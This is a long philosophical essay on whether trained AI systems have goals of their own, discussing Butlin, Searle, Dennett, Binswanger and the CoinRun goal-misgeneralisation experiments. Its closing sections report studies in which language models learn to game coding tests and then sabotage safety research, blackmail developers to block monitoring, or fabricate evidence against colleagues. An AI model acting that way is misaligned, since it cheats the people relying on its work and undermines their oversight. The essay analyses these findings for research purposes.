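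where γ is slightly less than 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

In an invented game, a player can take either a coin, which scores 1 point and ends the game, or a key, which scores nothing but opens a door that scores 10. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction is half of the quantity above. The first time the player takes the key and opens the door, the estimate for the door rises from 0 to 5, while the estimate for the key stays at 0. The second time, the correction for the key is half of 0.9 × 5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1, so the player will now usually take the key, even though taking it has never scored a point.

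AlexNet could never learn anything like this, because its answer to one picture does not affect which picture comes next, and its training compares each answer only with the label for that picture. Butlin concludes that something is an agent if and only if it learned to produce some of its outputs through a process sensitive to instrumental value. This means the process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and "functions to promote" some form of feedback over whole episodes.

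Butlin's definition of having a goal uses the phrase "functions to promote", which may assume the purpose it is meant to explain. He later replaces the phrase with the condition that the changes made in learning follow rules that make greater reward more likely in most environments. Anyone could check this by running the rules in many environments, so the definition isn't circular in its wording. Butlin also observes that every real case of learning comes from natural selection or intelligent design, and says this should make us more confident that learning can set standards of success. But the dependence on design gives anyone trying to derive purpose from a purposeless process a reason to be less confident.

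Butlin sets out to justify the impression that reinforcement learners are agents and image classifiers are not, so his account's agreement with that impression is weak evidence that the account is correct. He says that applying it to animals, plants and parts of organisms would be a better test, but he does not carry out that test.

Butlin's treatment of mimics is harder to accept. An engineer can record what a reinforcement learner does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. Butlin says the copy isn't an agent even if it behaves identically, because its training was never sensitive to the connection between the key and the door. That connection explains why the original takes the key in the recordings, but the copy was trained only to match them. This position is consistent, and it resembles Millikan's view of your accidental double's heart.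 But it means that once we know how a system behaves, knowing whether it has a "goal" in Butlin's sense doesn't help us predict what it will do.

Butlin acknowledges this limit and distinguishes his sense of "goal" from the one psychologists use when they contrast goal-directed behaviour with habit. DQN has a goal on his account, but if somebody removed the door, its estimate for taking the key would still be 2.25 on the next turn. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) attributes something closer to acting for reasons only to systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead. Such a system could stop taking the key as soon as its model no longer contained a door.

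The one-weight policy fails Butlin's test altogether. It solves a bandit problem, and Butlin says that systems for solving such problems are generally not agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. If he is right, training can select A for its rewarded result in a system that has no goal. "Training selected it for reaching coins" is then not enough to establish "its goal is to reach coins", even when the selection is real. The CoinRun agent does better on the test, because each of its moves changes what it sees next and its training rewards a whole run through a level.

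### Language models with two kinds of training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of existing text. The text supplies the right answer, and the model's prediction doesn't change what comes next. Butlin therefore classes this stage with supervised learning and denies that a model trained only in this way is an agent. When people use the model to write a paragraph, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, but this doesn't happen during this stage of training.

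Most chat models then go through further training. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and the developers train the model to produce responses with high ratings, usually by reinforcement learning. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, an early example, but reaches no verdict on it. He says that to produce one output for the sake of later ones, a model would need training in which its outputs affected its later inputs, and some way of evaluating sequences of outputs. Training on ratings seems to supply both, since each word of a response affects the choice of the next and the rating is for the whole response.

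But this depends on what we count as one output. If each word is an output, writing a response is a long episode in which early words can be reinforced for what they lead to. If the whole response is the output, each episode has one prompt, one output and one rating, which makes it a bandit problem. Butlin faces the same choice with translation programs that compare several possible sentences before choosing one, and he counts the whole sentence as the output. By that standard, a model trained on ratings of single replies isn't an agent, though the same model with the same training could count as one if we treated each word as an output.

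Developers also train current models on longer tasks, where this difficulty disappears. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the result comes back as text that the model must respond to. The model's outputs therefore change its later inputs through something outside the model, as the player's moves do in an Atari game. A reward for finishing the task can make the model more likely to use a command that earned no reward by itself, such as one that lists the files in a folder. If DQN has goals on Butlin's account, a model trained this way should have them too.

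It wouldn't follow that everything the model does serves such a goal. Butlin attributes agency to a system based on its actions, and an output counts as an action only if the right kind of process explains it. Suppose that a model trained only on prediction checks its arithmetic in 90 per cent of its answers, and that reinforcement raises this to 95. Most of the habit comes from human-written text, and the reward explains only the last five percentage points. If the rate had started at 1 per cent, the reward would explain nearly all of it. In both cases the prediction stage supplies the variation. If the model had checked its arithmetic only once in a million answers after that stage, reinforcement would hardly ever have had an instance to strengthen. Anyone who claims that training selected the model for an effect therefore needs to know which stage produced the behaviour, and the obvious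 way to find out is to compare the model before and after reinforcement.

Developers can also use ratings without reinforcement learning. Goldstein and Levinstein mention one such method, direct preference optimisation, which takes recorded pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The model isn't interacting with anything during these updates, so under Butlin's conditions this method doesn't seem to create an agent. Two chat models could then give much the same answers even though only one had goals. A reader who finds this absurd has a reason to look for goals in what a system does now, regardless of how it was trained.

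### Whether learning presupposes an objective

Calling the process learning may already be circular. Gershman says learning differs from other kinds of change in that it brings improvement, at least on average or in the long run, as measured by an objective function, which scores each way a system might perform. Wear and tear also changes a robot, but Gershman doesn't count this as learning because we can't understand it as performance getting better. If we need an objective to recognise learning, then perhaps saying "it learned this objective" assumes the objective.

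The definition has a problem if it allows any objective at all. A robot's worn joint gets steadily looser, so the robot counts as learning if the objective is looseness. We could exclude that objective because nobody wants loose joints, but then whether something is learning would depend on what people want.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to weaken the connection. They think researchers wrongly treat learning as a search that can stop once it finds a solution, and they would rather treat it as adaptation that may never end. They also doubt that a reward can express every goal. It can do so only if, among other conditions, a person can rank any two outcomes, and some people may have no ranking between, say, justice and happiness. But Abel and colleagues leave open how to define learning as adaptation or measure its progress, and "adaptation"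 also suggests getting better at something.

A causal test does more to answer the charge. In the one-weight policy, the reward is one of the numbers that the update uses. If we swap the rewards, so that B gets 1 and A gets 0, the same rule makes the average change −0.25, which makes B more probable. We can identify the objective by making such changes and seeing which way the policy moves, without asking what would count as good performance. Looseness may speed up the wear in the worn joint, but the joint has no corresponding number that we could change to make the same friction tighten it.

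Even if Gershman's definition is right, it refers to the training objective, not to a goal of the trained network. The argument would be circular only if someone equated the two and then used the training objective to prove that the network has a goal.

Gershman's own proposal about where objectives come from is an agent that would choose its own goals, scoring each by how much better it can expect to do than it now predicts. A goal that would bring 0.8 scores 0 if the agent already predicts 0.8, while one that would bring 0.5 scores 0.3 if the agent predicts only 0.2, so the agent takes up the second goal. As the prediction improves, the score shrinks and the agent moves on. Gershman calls this higher-order objective a subjective function because it depends on the agent's state, whereas the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning is defined the same way for every agent. He has not yet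 fully worked out an algorithm.

An agent like this would have goals that nobody had listed in advance, and it would choose them entirely by arithmetic. It would not have chosen the rule for scoring them, though. We could add a second rule for choosing the first, but the series has to end in a rule the agent did not choose, which in a machine is normally one that somebody wrote.

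## Whose goal it is, the system's or its trainers'

In CoinRun, someone set the reward for reaching a coin at 10. If training gave the agent the goal of reaching coins, that goal may belong to whoever set the reward rather than to the agent, just as a shopping list gets its meaning from the shopper. The sample claim would then be true only as a remark about people and their purpose.

### Derived and original intentionality

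The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk because people use the word that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, the aboutness that a thing has only because minds use or design it. The shopper's thought of milk seems to have what they call original, or intrinsic, intentionality, since nobody has to interpret the thought for it to be about milk. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *speech acts and intentionality*, John Searle's theory of language grounds the derived intentionality of words in the intrinsic intentionality of the mind and brain.

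In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a program is never enough to produce intentionality. He knew no Chinese, and he imagined himself in a room with English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. By following the rules, he gives answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. The symbols mean something only to the people outside. He thought that giving the computer a camera and legs would not help, because he could also do a robot's calculations without knowing that some of the symbols came from a camera and others moved the legs.

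A person could also do the CoinRun network's calculations with pencil and paper and never learn that there was a coin. If having a goal means having a mental state about coins, Searle's argument is a serious objection to the sample claim. The argument doesn't affect the claim if it means only that the character on the screen will turn back for a coin that has moved, because doing the calculations by hand would not change where the character goes.

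Searle concluded that anything capable of producing original intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, but he did not say that only living things could have it. He also concluded that designing a program would not supply those powers, which gives us a reason to doubt that a trained network has a goal of its own. It does not follow that the network has its trainers' goal instead, since it might have no goal.

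The usual reply is that some machines have more than derived intentionality. Daniel Dennett instead argued that people, too, have only derived intentionality. In one of his examples, the state an American vending machine enters when it accepts a coin means "quarter" only because its owners want quarters. If they ship the machine to Panama, where some quarter-balboa coins have the same size and weight, nothing inside it changes, but accepting an American quarter is now a mistake.

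Most of Dennett's opponents agree about vending machines, so he offers them a harder case. Suppose you want to sleep until 2401, and you build a robot to protect your capsule. It has to find energy, avoid danger, make plans and bargain with other robots. However clever it becomes, all its goals derive from your wish to survive. But Dennett, following Richard Dawkins, describes people as machines that natural selection built to preserve genes. He concludes that if the robot's intentionality is derived, so is ours. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (Nanay, 2006) quotes a passage in which he writes that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper.

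The difficulty is that genes have no wishes from which ours could derive. Dennett says natural selection itself is the original source, although it has no foresight and represents nothing. If he means literally that selection has intentionality, his explanation starts with something like a mind and again faces the charge of circularity. If he means it figuratively, then real intentionality can come from a process that has none. The second reading helps the sample claim, because a goal could then be real even though something outside the agent produced it. But we would still need evidence that this particular agent has one.

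Nanay objects that Dennett relies on the disputed claim that selection can explain why an individual has a trait. Suppose an animal has a son and a daughter, and a mutation gives the daughter a useful trait. The son dies young, and the daughter passes the trait to her own daughter. Elliott Sober would say that the granddaughter has the trait because she inherited it from her mother, and that her uncle's death made no difference to whether she has it. Karen Neander replies that selection does help explain an individual's traits when its effects accumulate over generations. As Nanay allows, Dennett may not need to settle this, because selection could explain why the human population has intentionality even if it could not explain why a particular person does.

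Training has no equivalent of the uncle. Each update changes the same network that goes on to act, so past rewards help explain why that network has its present weights. If Sober is right, this makes a machine's goals more open to explanation from outside than ours are, and Dennett's comparison fails. But explaining a goal from outside doesn't make it someone else's. Nanay treats external explanation as necessary but not sufficient for derived intentionality. If parents pay a child for every hour at the piano and she grows up to love playing, the love is hers even though their payments explain it.

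Fred Dretske thought that learning might make a similar difference to machines. He told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality, though it could not have it when it was first made. Its designers assign functions to its internal states, but its later experience could give those states functions that nobody had assigned. Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be mistaken, and that nothing marks the end of an animal's learning period. Developers of neural networks often do mark an end to learning, by freezing the weights before they release the system. Fodor's objection is therefore weaker for these networks than for animals, but it still applies to any network that goes on learning in use.

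### When the reward pays for the wrong thing

Suppose a farmer wants to clear 40 stones from a field and trains a robot to put them in piles. The training signal is 1 each time a stone lands on a pile. Carrying a stone from the field takes a minute, while lifting one off a pile and dropping it back takes ten seconds. In an hour, a robot can earn 40 by clearing all 40 stones or 360 by repeatedly dropping the same one. If the robot ever tries dropping a stone again, training will probably strengthen that behavior.

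This is a misspecified reward, one that reinforces something other than what the trainers want. OpenAI described a real case in 2016, from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the way. The trained agent steered the boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and never finished the race.

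The farmer's case separates three things:

- She wanted a clear field.
- The signal paid for stones landing on piles.
- The robot lifts and drops one stone.

What a system does need not match the signal either, as with the CoinRun agents that ran past a coin in a new place.

Binswanger describes a similar problem in philosophical argument in a letter published by Check Your Premises. In fairy tales, a man wishes for a chest of gold and a genie puts it at the bottom of the sea. As a child, Binswanger thought the man could protect himself by making his wish more detailed. He later decided that nobody could close every loophole, and that a statement always depends on its context. The update rule has only the number, so it lacks the context that a person who hears "pile up the stones" can usually supply.

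The farmer's wish affects her robot only through what she does about it, such as choosing the signal. If a neighbour who wants his stones worn smooth by repeated dropping trains an identical robot on an identical field, with the same program, signal and random numbers, the two robots will end up with exactly the same weights. If the farmer instead rewards her robot only for stones that are still on a pile at nightfall, it will probably learn something else, even though she wants the same thing as before.

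A rock used as a paperweight, by contrast, becomes a doorstop as soon as its owner wants one. If a trained robot's goal also depended only on what its trainer wanted, the farmer's robot would have the goal of clearing the field and the neighbour's would have the goal of smoothing stones. Neither goal would explain why both robots do the same thing. So a goal that we ascribe to a trained system to predict its behaviour can't depend only on what its trainers wanted.

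This doesn't prove that the robot has original intentionality, because derived intentionality is compatible with a result that surprises everyone. A misprinted recipe may call for a cup of salt when nobody wanted one, and its words still get their meaning from people.

It also leaves the farmer the right to say what the robot is for. She can reasonably call it faulty and send it back, even though it scores very well on the signal. Saul Kripke, writing about rules and meaning, discussed the idea that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended, which is plausible for an artefact's function. "This robot is for clearing fields" and "this robot keeps dropping stones on piles" can both be true, but the farmer can use only the second to predict what she will find when she returns.

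Trainers rarely stop after one round of training. If the farmer sees the robot playing with one stone, she will change the signal and train it again, and she may repeat this until the field is clear. Her wish for a clear field then helps explain the robot's final behaviour, because she would have stopped earlier if she had wanted smooth stones. She has chosen among signals much as a breeder chooses among horses. It is therefore reasonable to credit her with the result and hold her responsible for it, but the finished robot would behave the same way even if she later changed her mind.

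### Binswanger's robot and its footprints

The stones come from Binswanger. In 1971 the philosopher Robert Nozick criticized Ayn Rand's argument that only living things can have values. Rand had imagined an immortal, indestructible robot, and Nozick asked why it couldn't read her novel *Atlas Shrugged*, find the arguments convincing and act on them. Binswanger replied in a long letter dated August 25, 1977. When Binswanger telephoned some weeks later, Nozick said he had added the letter to a big pile of papers on his desk and might never get to it.

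Binswanger first replies to Nozick that the robot would be convinced by the argument that it can't have values. In his main reply, he considers a robot that gathers stones into piles. He asks what, apart from its designers' goals, would distinguish the piles, as a goal, from the footprints the robot leaves on the way. He thinks nothing would, because the robot cannot die and feels no pleasure or pain. Reading a novel might change its movements, but the results would still make no difference to it.

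A training history seems to provide the missing distinction. If designers rewarded the robot for each stone on a pile, its footprints are like the noise that action A made in the one-weight policy. Removing the footprints would not have changed the updates, but removing the reward for piles would have. Binswanger's argument is stronger for a robot that engineers had programmed by hand, because it would have no such history.

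He could answer that the reward is just the designers' goal in another form, so we should set it aside too. But the farmer's reward differed from her goal, and she was annoyed when she discovered this. The designers also gave the robot its arms, so setting aside their goals can't mean setting aside everything they put into it.

Binswanger's better answer is that distinguishing a result does not make it a goal. In the letter, he says that action towards a goal implies that the agent "has something at stake". The training history shows that training selected the robot for making piles, but not that the robot benefits from them.

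That seems right, but it weakens the case for requiring a stake. According to the letter, we need to refer to life because otherwise we could not tell an action's goal from its other effects. Training gives us another way to tell them apart, at least for this robot. The remaining reason to require a stake is the idea that a goal must matter to whoever has it. This is natural to think about people, but it is hard to say whether it is part of what "goal" means or only true of the cases we know best.

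A dying woman who leaves money to strangers may be a counterexample, because she has a goal although her own survival is no longer at stake. Binswanger considers a related objection, that someone who has chosen to live might use spare time for things that do nothing for life. He replies that there is no spare time, because every pursuit uses energy and so either helps or harms a person's life. But a pursuit can affect someone's life without being aimed at it. For example, the robot's piling would drain a battery if Rand had not made the robot indestructible.

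### Robots that can fail to survive

In a passage reproduced by Check Your Premises, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Rand's robot example. It argues that real robots can be damaged or destroyed through their own failure to do things well, so they can have values in a straightforward sense. It also says that Rand's argument begs the question by assuming that something non-living cannot be harmed.

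A cleaning robot has to find its charger before its battery runs out, so its continued running depends on what it does, as a plant's life depends on taking up water. Binswanger might point out that we can recharge the robot after a week, while a dried-out plant is usually dead. This is only a difference of degree, because tardigrades, tiny animals that live in moss and water, can dry out almost completely and revive years later.

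Binswanger can more easily appeal to the robot's history. If the robot looks for its charger because engineers wanted it to, past benefits to robots do not explain the behaviour. But engineers could build many robots, let them vary, and copy only those that had kept themselves running. Finding the charger would then have helped earlier robots last, which would explain why later ones look for it. He would have to say either that these robots were in some sense alive or that his conditions were not enough.

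A trained model's survival usually does not depend on its own actions in this way. Its weights are stored in a file that does not deteriorate when the model answers badly. Developers may delete a model that performs poorly, so its continued existence can depend on its performance, but only because of what the developers want. Milk yield in dairy cows is a similar case. Farmers keep and breed the cows that give the most milk, so high yields have helped cows stay alive, which partly explains why cows today give so much. Taken literally, Binswanger's definition seems to make the surplus milk a goal of the cow, though most people would call it the farmer's goal. If he excluded benefits that depend on somebody else's wishes, he would also exclude the benefit a model gets from pleasing its developers.

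Some philosophers think an organism's stake comes from the way it maintains itself. Moss and Nicholson (2012) introduce several such accounts in *On nature and normativity*. James Barham holds that purpose, need and well-being are real features of all living things. Wayne Christensen rejects the idea that functions come from natural selection, and bases them on the organisation that holds a living system together and explains its existence. Georg Toepfer describes an organism as a cycle of interdependent processes that together maintain the whole.

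These accounts give different answers from Neander's and Millikan's. Your accidental double would have a heart with a function as soon as it began keeping the body alive. A trained network that does nothing to maintain itself would have no purpose of its own, however long training had selected it for something. Toepfer adds that we can understand what an organism is only in terms of purpose. If so, self-maintenance can't by itself show how purpose arose from something that had none. The earlier reply to Kant's followers, about tracing atoms through a tree, would also help here.

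Nahas thinks accounts based on self-maintenance explain where purpose comes from better than they explain the variety of things organisms pursue. He prefers to say that an agent pursues a way of life through many activities that fit together over its life cycle. He acknowledges that the approach he builds on may leave it unclear which things count as agents. A robot that only piles stones seems a poor candidate, but a system that did many connected things over several years would be harder to rule out.

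The choice between selection and self-maintenance also matters in environmental ethics. In *Teleology and biocentrism*, Holm (2017) asks which could better support the view that every living thing has a good of its own. If selection were enough to give something a good of its own, it would be hard to deny one to a network that training had selected for an effect. Even someone who accepts that training selected a network for X therefore has a reason not to infer that X is good for it.

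### Binswanger's conditions and a trained model

Binswanger's letter discusses an imaginary robot. The verdicts below come from applying his three conditions to a language model on a company's servers. They are this author's, and Binswanger might disagree with them.

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The action is self-generated | Doubtful | The weights help determine the output, but the power comes from outside and the model does nothing to obtain it |
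| The result has value-significance for the agent | Not met | The weights last just as well after a bad answer, and there is no established evidence that the model feels anything |
| That value-significance causes the action | Not met | Rewards and prediction errors shaped the weights, not benefits to the model's survival |

The first verdict depends on where we draw the model's boundary. If we include the servers and their power supply, the energy comes from inside, but a power station hardly seems an integral part of a language model. A robot with its own battery and solar panel would be a clearer case of a system with an internal energy source.

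The third condition is closer to being met than the table may suggest. As with the heart, the results of past actions explain why the system now acts as it does, but with a reward in place of a survival benefit. Someone who accepts Binswanger's causal pattern but not his survival requirement could therefore say that a trained model has goals. Someone who accepts all three conditions should say that the only goals involved are those of the people who train and use it.

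### Equal performance, different organisation

An experiment with simulated organisms suggests another reason why a goal might not belong to the system that appears to have it. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes "animats" that live in a grid 16 squares wide and 36 high. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right, and an animat has to move sideways to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. A network of on-off elements controls each animat, with two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden elements in between.

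Fifty populations of animats began with no connections in their networks. A program selected the animats that correctly caught or avoided the most blocks, copied them with random mutations, and repeated this for 60,000 generations. Animats that made no mistakes evolved in 13 populations. Six of these 13 had feedback connections, through which elements could affect one another in a loop.

Seen from outside, all the perfect animats equally fit the description "it tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones". Albantakis asks whether it also describes anything that matters within the system. One way to check is to measure how much an investigator can learn about the blocks from an animat's internal states, beyond what its sensors already show. In a similar task, larger animats with ten hidden elements reached only about 0.6 bits on this measure. One bit is enough to distinguish two equally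 likely possibilities. Even a high score would show only that an investigator could read this information from the network, not that the network used it.

She therefore looks at how the elements constrain one another. If an element switches on only when both its inputs were on, then finding it on leaves only one of the four possible input combinations. Its state can also limit what later elements do. Integrated information theory, which Albantakis uses, combines such constraints into a quantity called Φ (phi). Φ is roughly the information lost when one divides a system in the way that loses the least. It is above zero if every part affects the rest and the rest affects it, and zero if signals only pass forward, from sensors to hidden elements to motors.

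Albantakis compares two of the perfect animats. In one, signals only pass forward, so she regards it as a series of switches around which an observer can draw a boundary anywhere. In the other, two hidden elements affect each other, and she regards this pair as a "causally autonomous entity", with a boundary that does not depend on an observer. But even the second animat has at most three mechanisms, and she writes that the animats are still a long way from being agents with intrinsic goals.

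Scientists disagree about integrated information theory, and a pair of switches seems very simple to count as an individual. The comparison is still useful to someone who doubts the theory. Both animats evolved under the same rule and perform equally well, so we can't tell from the rule or the score whether an animat contains a single thing that a goal could belong to.

Harder tasks may make integration more likely. When the animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, which takes more memory, they evolved networks with more feedback and higher Φ. Albantakis thinks such networks need fewer elements and connections to do the same job. But a large enough network without feedback could, in principle, do any of these tasks. On her view, the farmer could replace the robot's integrated controller with a larger one without feedback, and the robot would still move the same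 stones but would no longer contain an autonomous entity.

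## Whether the trained system pursues what training rewarded

The sample claim about CoinRun may be wrong about the goal even if it contains no hidden purpose. Even a correct claim may explain nothing if the speaker's only evidence for the goal is the behaviour that the goal is supposed to explain.

### Goals inferred from the behaviour they explain

Suppose a visitor watches the trained agent run to the coin in fifty levels and concludes that its goal is to reach coins. Asked why it ran to the coin in the last level, he says that reaching coins is its goal. Asked how he knows that, he cites the last level. His explanation is circular in the same way as saying that opium causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. If the agent had run into a wall and stayed there, he would have explained that just as easily by saying its goal was to reach walls.

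It is reasonable to infer a cause from its effect. A doctor can infer an infection from a fever and then explain the fever by the infection without arguing in a circle, because an infection has other effects too, and a blood test might prove her wrong. The visitor also needs evidence that could prove him wrong, which he might get from measurements of the network or from the agent's behavior under conditions he didn't use to infer the goal.

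Watching more levels of the same kind doesn't help, because if the coin is at the far right in all of them, "reach the coin" and "run right" always predict the same moves. Langosco and colleagues compare this to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a researcher observes behaviour and tries to work out what reward it serves. They cite Amin and Singh, who in 2016 distinguished two sources of ambiguity. The first is that doubling every reward leaves the best course of action unchanged, so no behaviour could reveal whether a coin is worth 10 or 20 to an agent. This ambiguity is harmless because the predicted behaviour is the same either way. The second arises when two rewards favour the same behaviour in every situation observed so far but different behaviour elsewhere. A new situation, such as the one in the coin experiment, can resolve it.

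### The coin experiment

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and touching the coin ended the level. Because the layouts varied, an agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The researchers then put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. Agents from separate training runs behaved in the same way.

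The researchers also trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels that had a randomly placed coin. They counted an agent that died or got stuck as a failure of capability, and one that missed the coin but reached the end as having the wrong goal. Wrong-goal failures became much rarer when only 2 per cent of training levels had a randomly placed coin, and rarer still with larger shares. The update rule suggests that this happened because an agent that ran past the coin in those levels earned nothing by reaching the end, so the reward no longer favoured going to the coin and going to the end equally.

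*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, repeated the experiment and varied how widely the coin was placed during training. Placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A little variation is not always enough, though. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, the agents kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

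Success rates can mislead here, because an agent that ignores coins will still bump into many of them. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, so the first figure alone does not show that the standard agent wanted coins. It may have done slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. It did not seek out the coin, and kept moving right past it. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so "ignored" is a slight exaggeration.

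This kind of failure, in which a system in new conditions competently pursues something other than what training rewarded, is called goal misgeneralisation. Unlike the farmer's robot, which scored very well on a misspecified reward, an agent that runs past the coin scores badly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but never define how low the reward has to be to count as this failure. For CoinRun, a reasonable standard is how many coins an agent gets when the coin is invisible, since an agent that gets no more than that when it can see the coins is not pursuing them.

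Moving the coin left at least two possible goals for the agent, running right and reaching the end wall, because running right also takes it to the wall. To separate them, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. The agent did end up there in ordinary levels, but the wall test is hard to reconcile with that location being its goal.

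Looking inside the agent would have suggested the wrong answer. During training, a part of the network called the critic estimates future reward, and this estimate is the "reward expected" in the update rule. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall.

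The sample claim is right that training selected these agents for reaching coins, but wrong that they pursue coins. A corrected version would say that this agent heads as far right as it can because, in training, moving right led to the coin and the coin brought the reward. The history it cites still involves no minds. That history does not explain why the agent learned to run right rather than to find coins, since both earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training tends to produce whichever goal is easier to learn, perhaps because it depends on simpler features or because the agent meets it more often. The original claim may well be true of agents trained with the coin moved in enough of the levels, although the game and the reward were the same.

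### What training leaves in the network

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues had already distinguished the objective used in training from an objective the trained system may have learned. They were mainly concerned with systems that search through options and choose those that score well on an internally represented objective. The coin experiment supports the broad distinction, but an agent can run right without comparing plans, and Langosco and colleagues say that the experiment does not demonstrate any learned search.

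Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that even an objective represented inside a system may be a poor guide to what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner that gets N plans for an operation from a language model, has a classifier estimate each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If one plan in a thousand tells the staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate, and the classifier rates such plans least likely to lead to a suit, the planner picks one about 1 per cent of the time when N is 10 and about 99 per cent of the time when N is 5,000. The inner objective is the same in both cases, but the behaviour depends on the language model and on N. This is a good reason not to call a scoring rule the system's goal as soon as one finds it. It doesn't justify going back to the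 training objective, though, which may describe the behaviour no better.

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes a system but is generally not what the system seeks. In the one-weight policy, for example, the reward appears in the update rule, but the policy never receives it. Turner mainly disputes the inference from "training selected it for getting reward" to "it seeks reward". Similarly, natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, yet people tend to care more about food and love than about having as many children as possible.

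In a reply reported in the online question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern maintains that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is plausible for systems such as DQN, which choose actions by predicted reward. But these predictions can misgeneralise too. If a system had chosen its moves by the CoinRun critic's estimates, it would have gone to the wall. Saying that it sought reward would have correctly described its calculation but would not have helped anyone predict where it would go.

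Turner has since acknowledged that language models are a harder case. Their training text discusses reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen a tendency to think about earning it. His test is to offer a system a choice between reward without the finished task and the finished task without reward. A system that reliably takes the reward is seeking it, however it makes the choice. Experiments can therefore largely settle this dispute.

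Belrose and Pope go further and doubt that training installs a distinct goal at all. They are criticising Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might scheme against their developers. Carlsmith mentions the idea of a "goal slot", whose contents one could swap while the rest of the system kept pursuing whatever was in it. Belrose and Pope think such a design would be wasteful, because a network that does one job well need not keep the abilities required for every other job. They expect training to produce many habits, each triggered by certain situations, which people may then summarise as a goal. They think Fodor was wrong to assume that the frog must have one exact inner target.

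They also dispute the argument that a trained system probably has an unwanted goal because so many unwanted goals fit the training record. A network can learn to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, even though there are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and almost all the rules that fit the examples give wrong answers for most of the other pairs. So we can't judge how probable each goal is from the number of rival goals alone, because it also depends on what networks learn easily. An easily learned goal can still be an unwanted one, as in CoinRun, where the network learned to run right.

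When critics focused on the discussion of the goal slot, Belrose replied that it was a fallback argument for readers who still accepted some version of counting. The case against counting can therefore succeed even if systems do have distinct goals.

The harder problem is with Belrose and Pope's positive claim that an AI's goals are easy to predict because training makes the system imitate the behaviour in its data. They also say that a system that behaves correctly in every situation it is likely to meet is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice. The CoinRun agent behaved correctly in its training levels, but moving the coin showed that its good behaviour had depended on the coin's position. Whether such dependence matters in practice depends on how well anyone can foresee the situations a system will meet. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question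 which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

### The same reward and different conduct later

Recent experiments have studied that question by keeping the rewarded behaviour the same and varying something else about training. Some concern reward hacking, in which a system earns reward without doing the task. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks where cheating was possible. The models learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, models still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

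Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated this comparison with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a publicly available language model. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest code would fail. The prompt hinted at two tricks, quitting before the tests ran or writing in the answers the tests expected. They then put the trained models in situations unlike the coding problems. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a system to monitor it. In another, it could invent evidence against a human colleague. They averaged these results with eight ratings from an automated audit to get an overall score, where a higher score meant worse conduct.

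By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly 100 per cent of the time. The five runs that learned to cheat with no special framing in the training prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36. When the prompt said that cheating counted as aligned behaviour, scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Training selected the models for passing the tests in both cases, so the selection history, stated at that level of detail, can't explain the difference in behaviour.

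Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's view of cheating beforehand by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak well of cheating, even when challenged. After it learned to cheat, however, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than any of the five runs without the documents. A separation this complete would arise by chance about once in 126 times, since there are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five. The documents had already made the model somewhat worse on the blackmail test before it learned to cheat, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out. What a model says about its values is therefore weak evidence of how it will act after more training.

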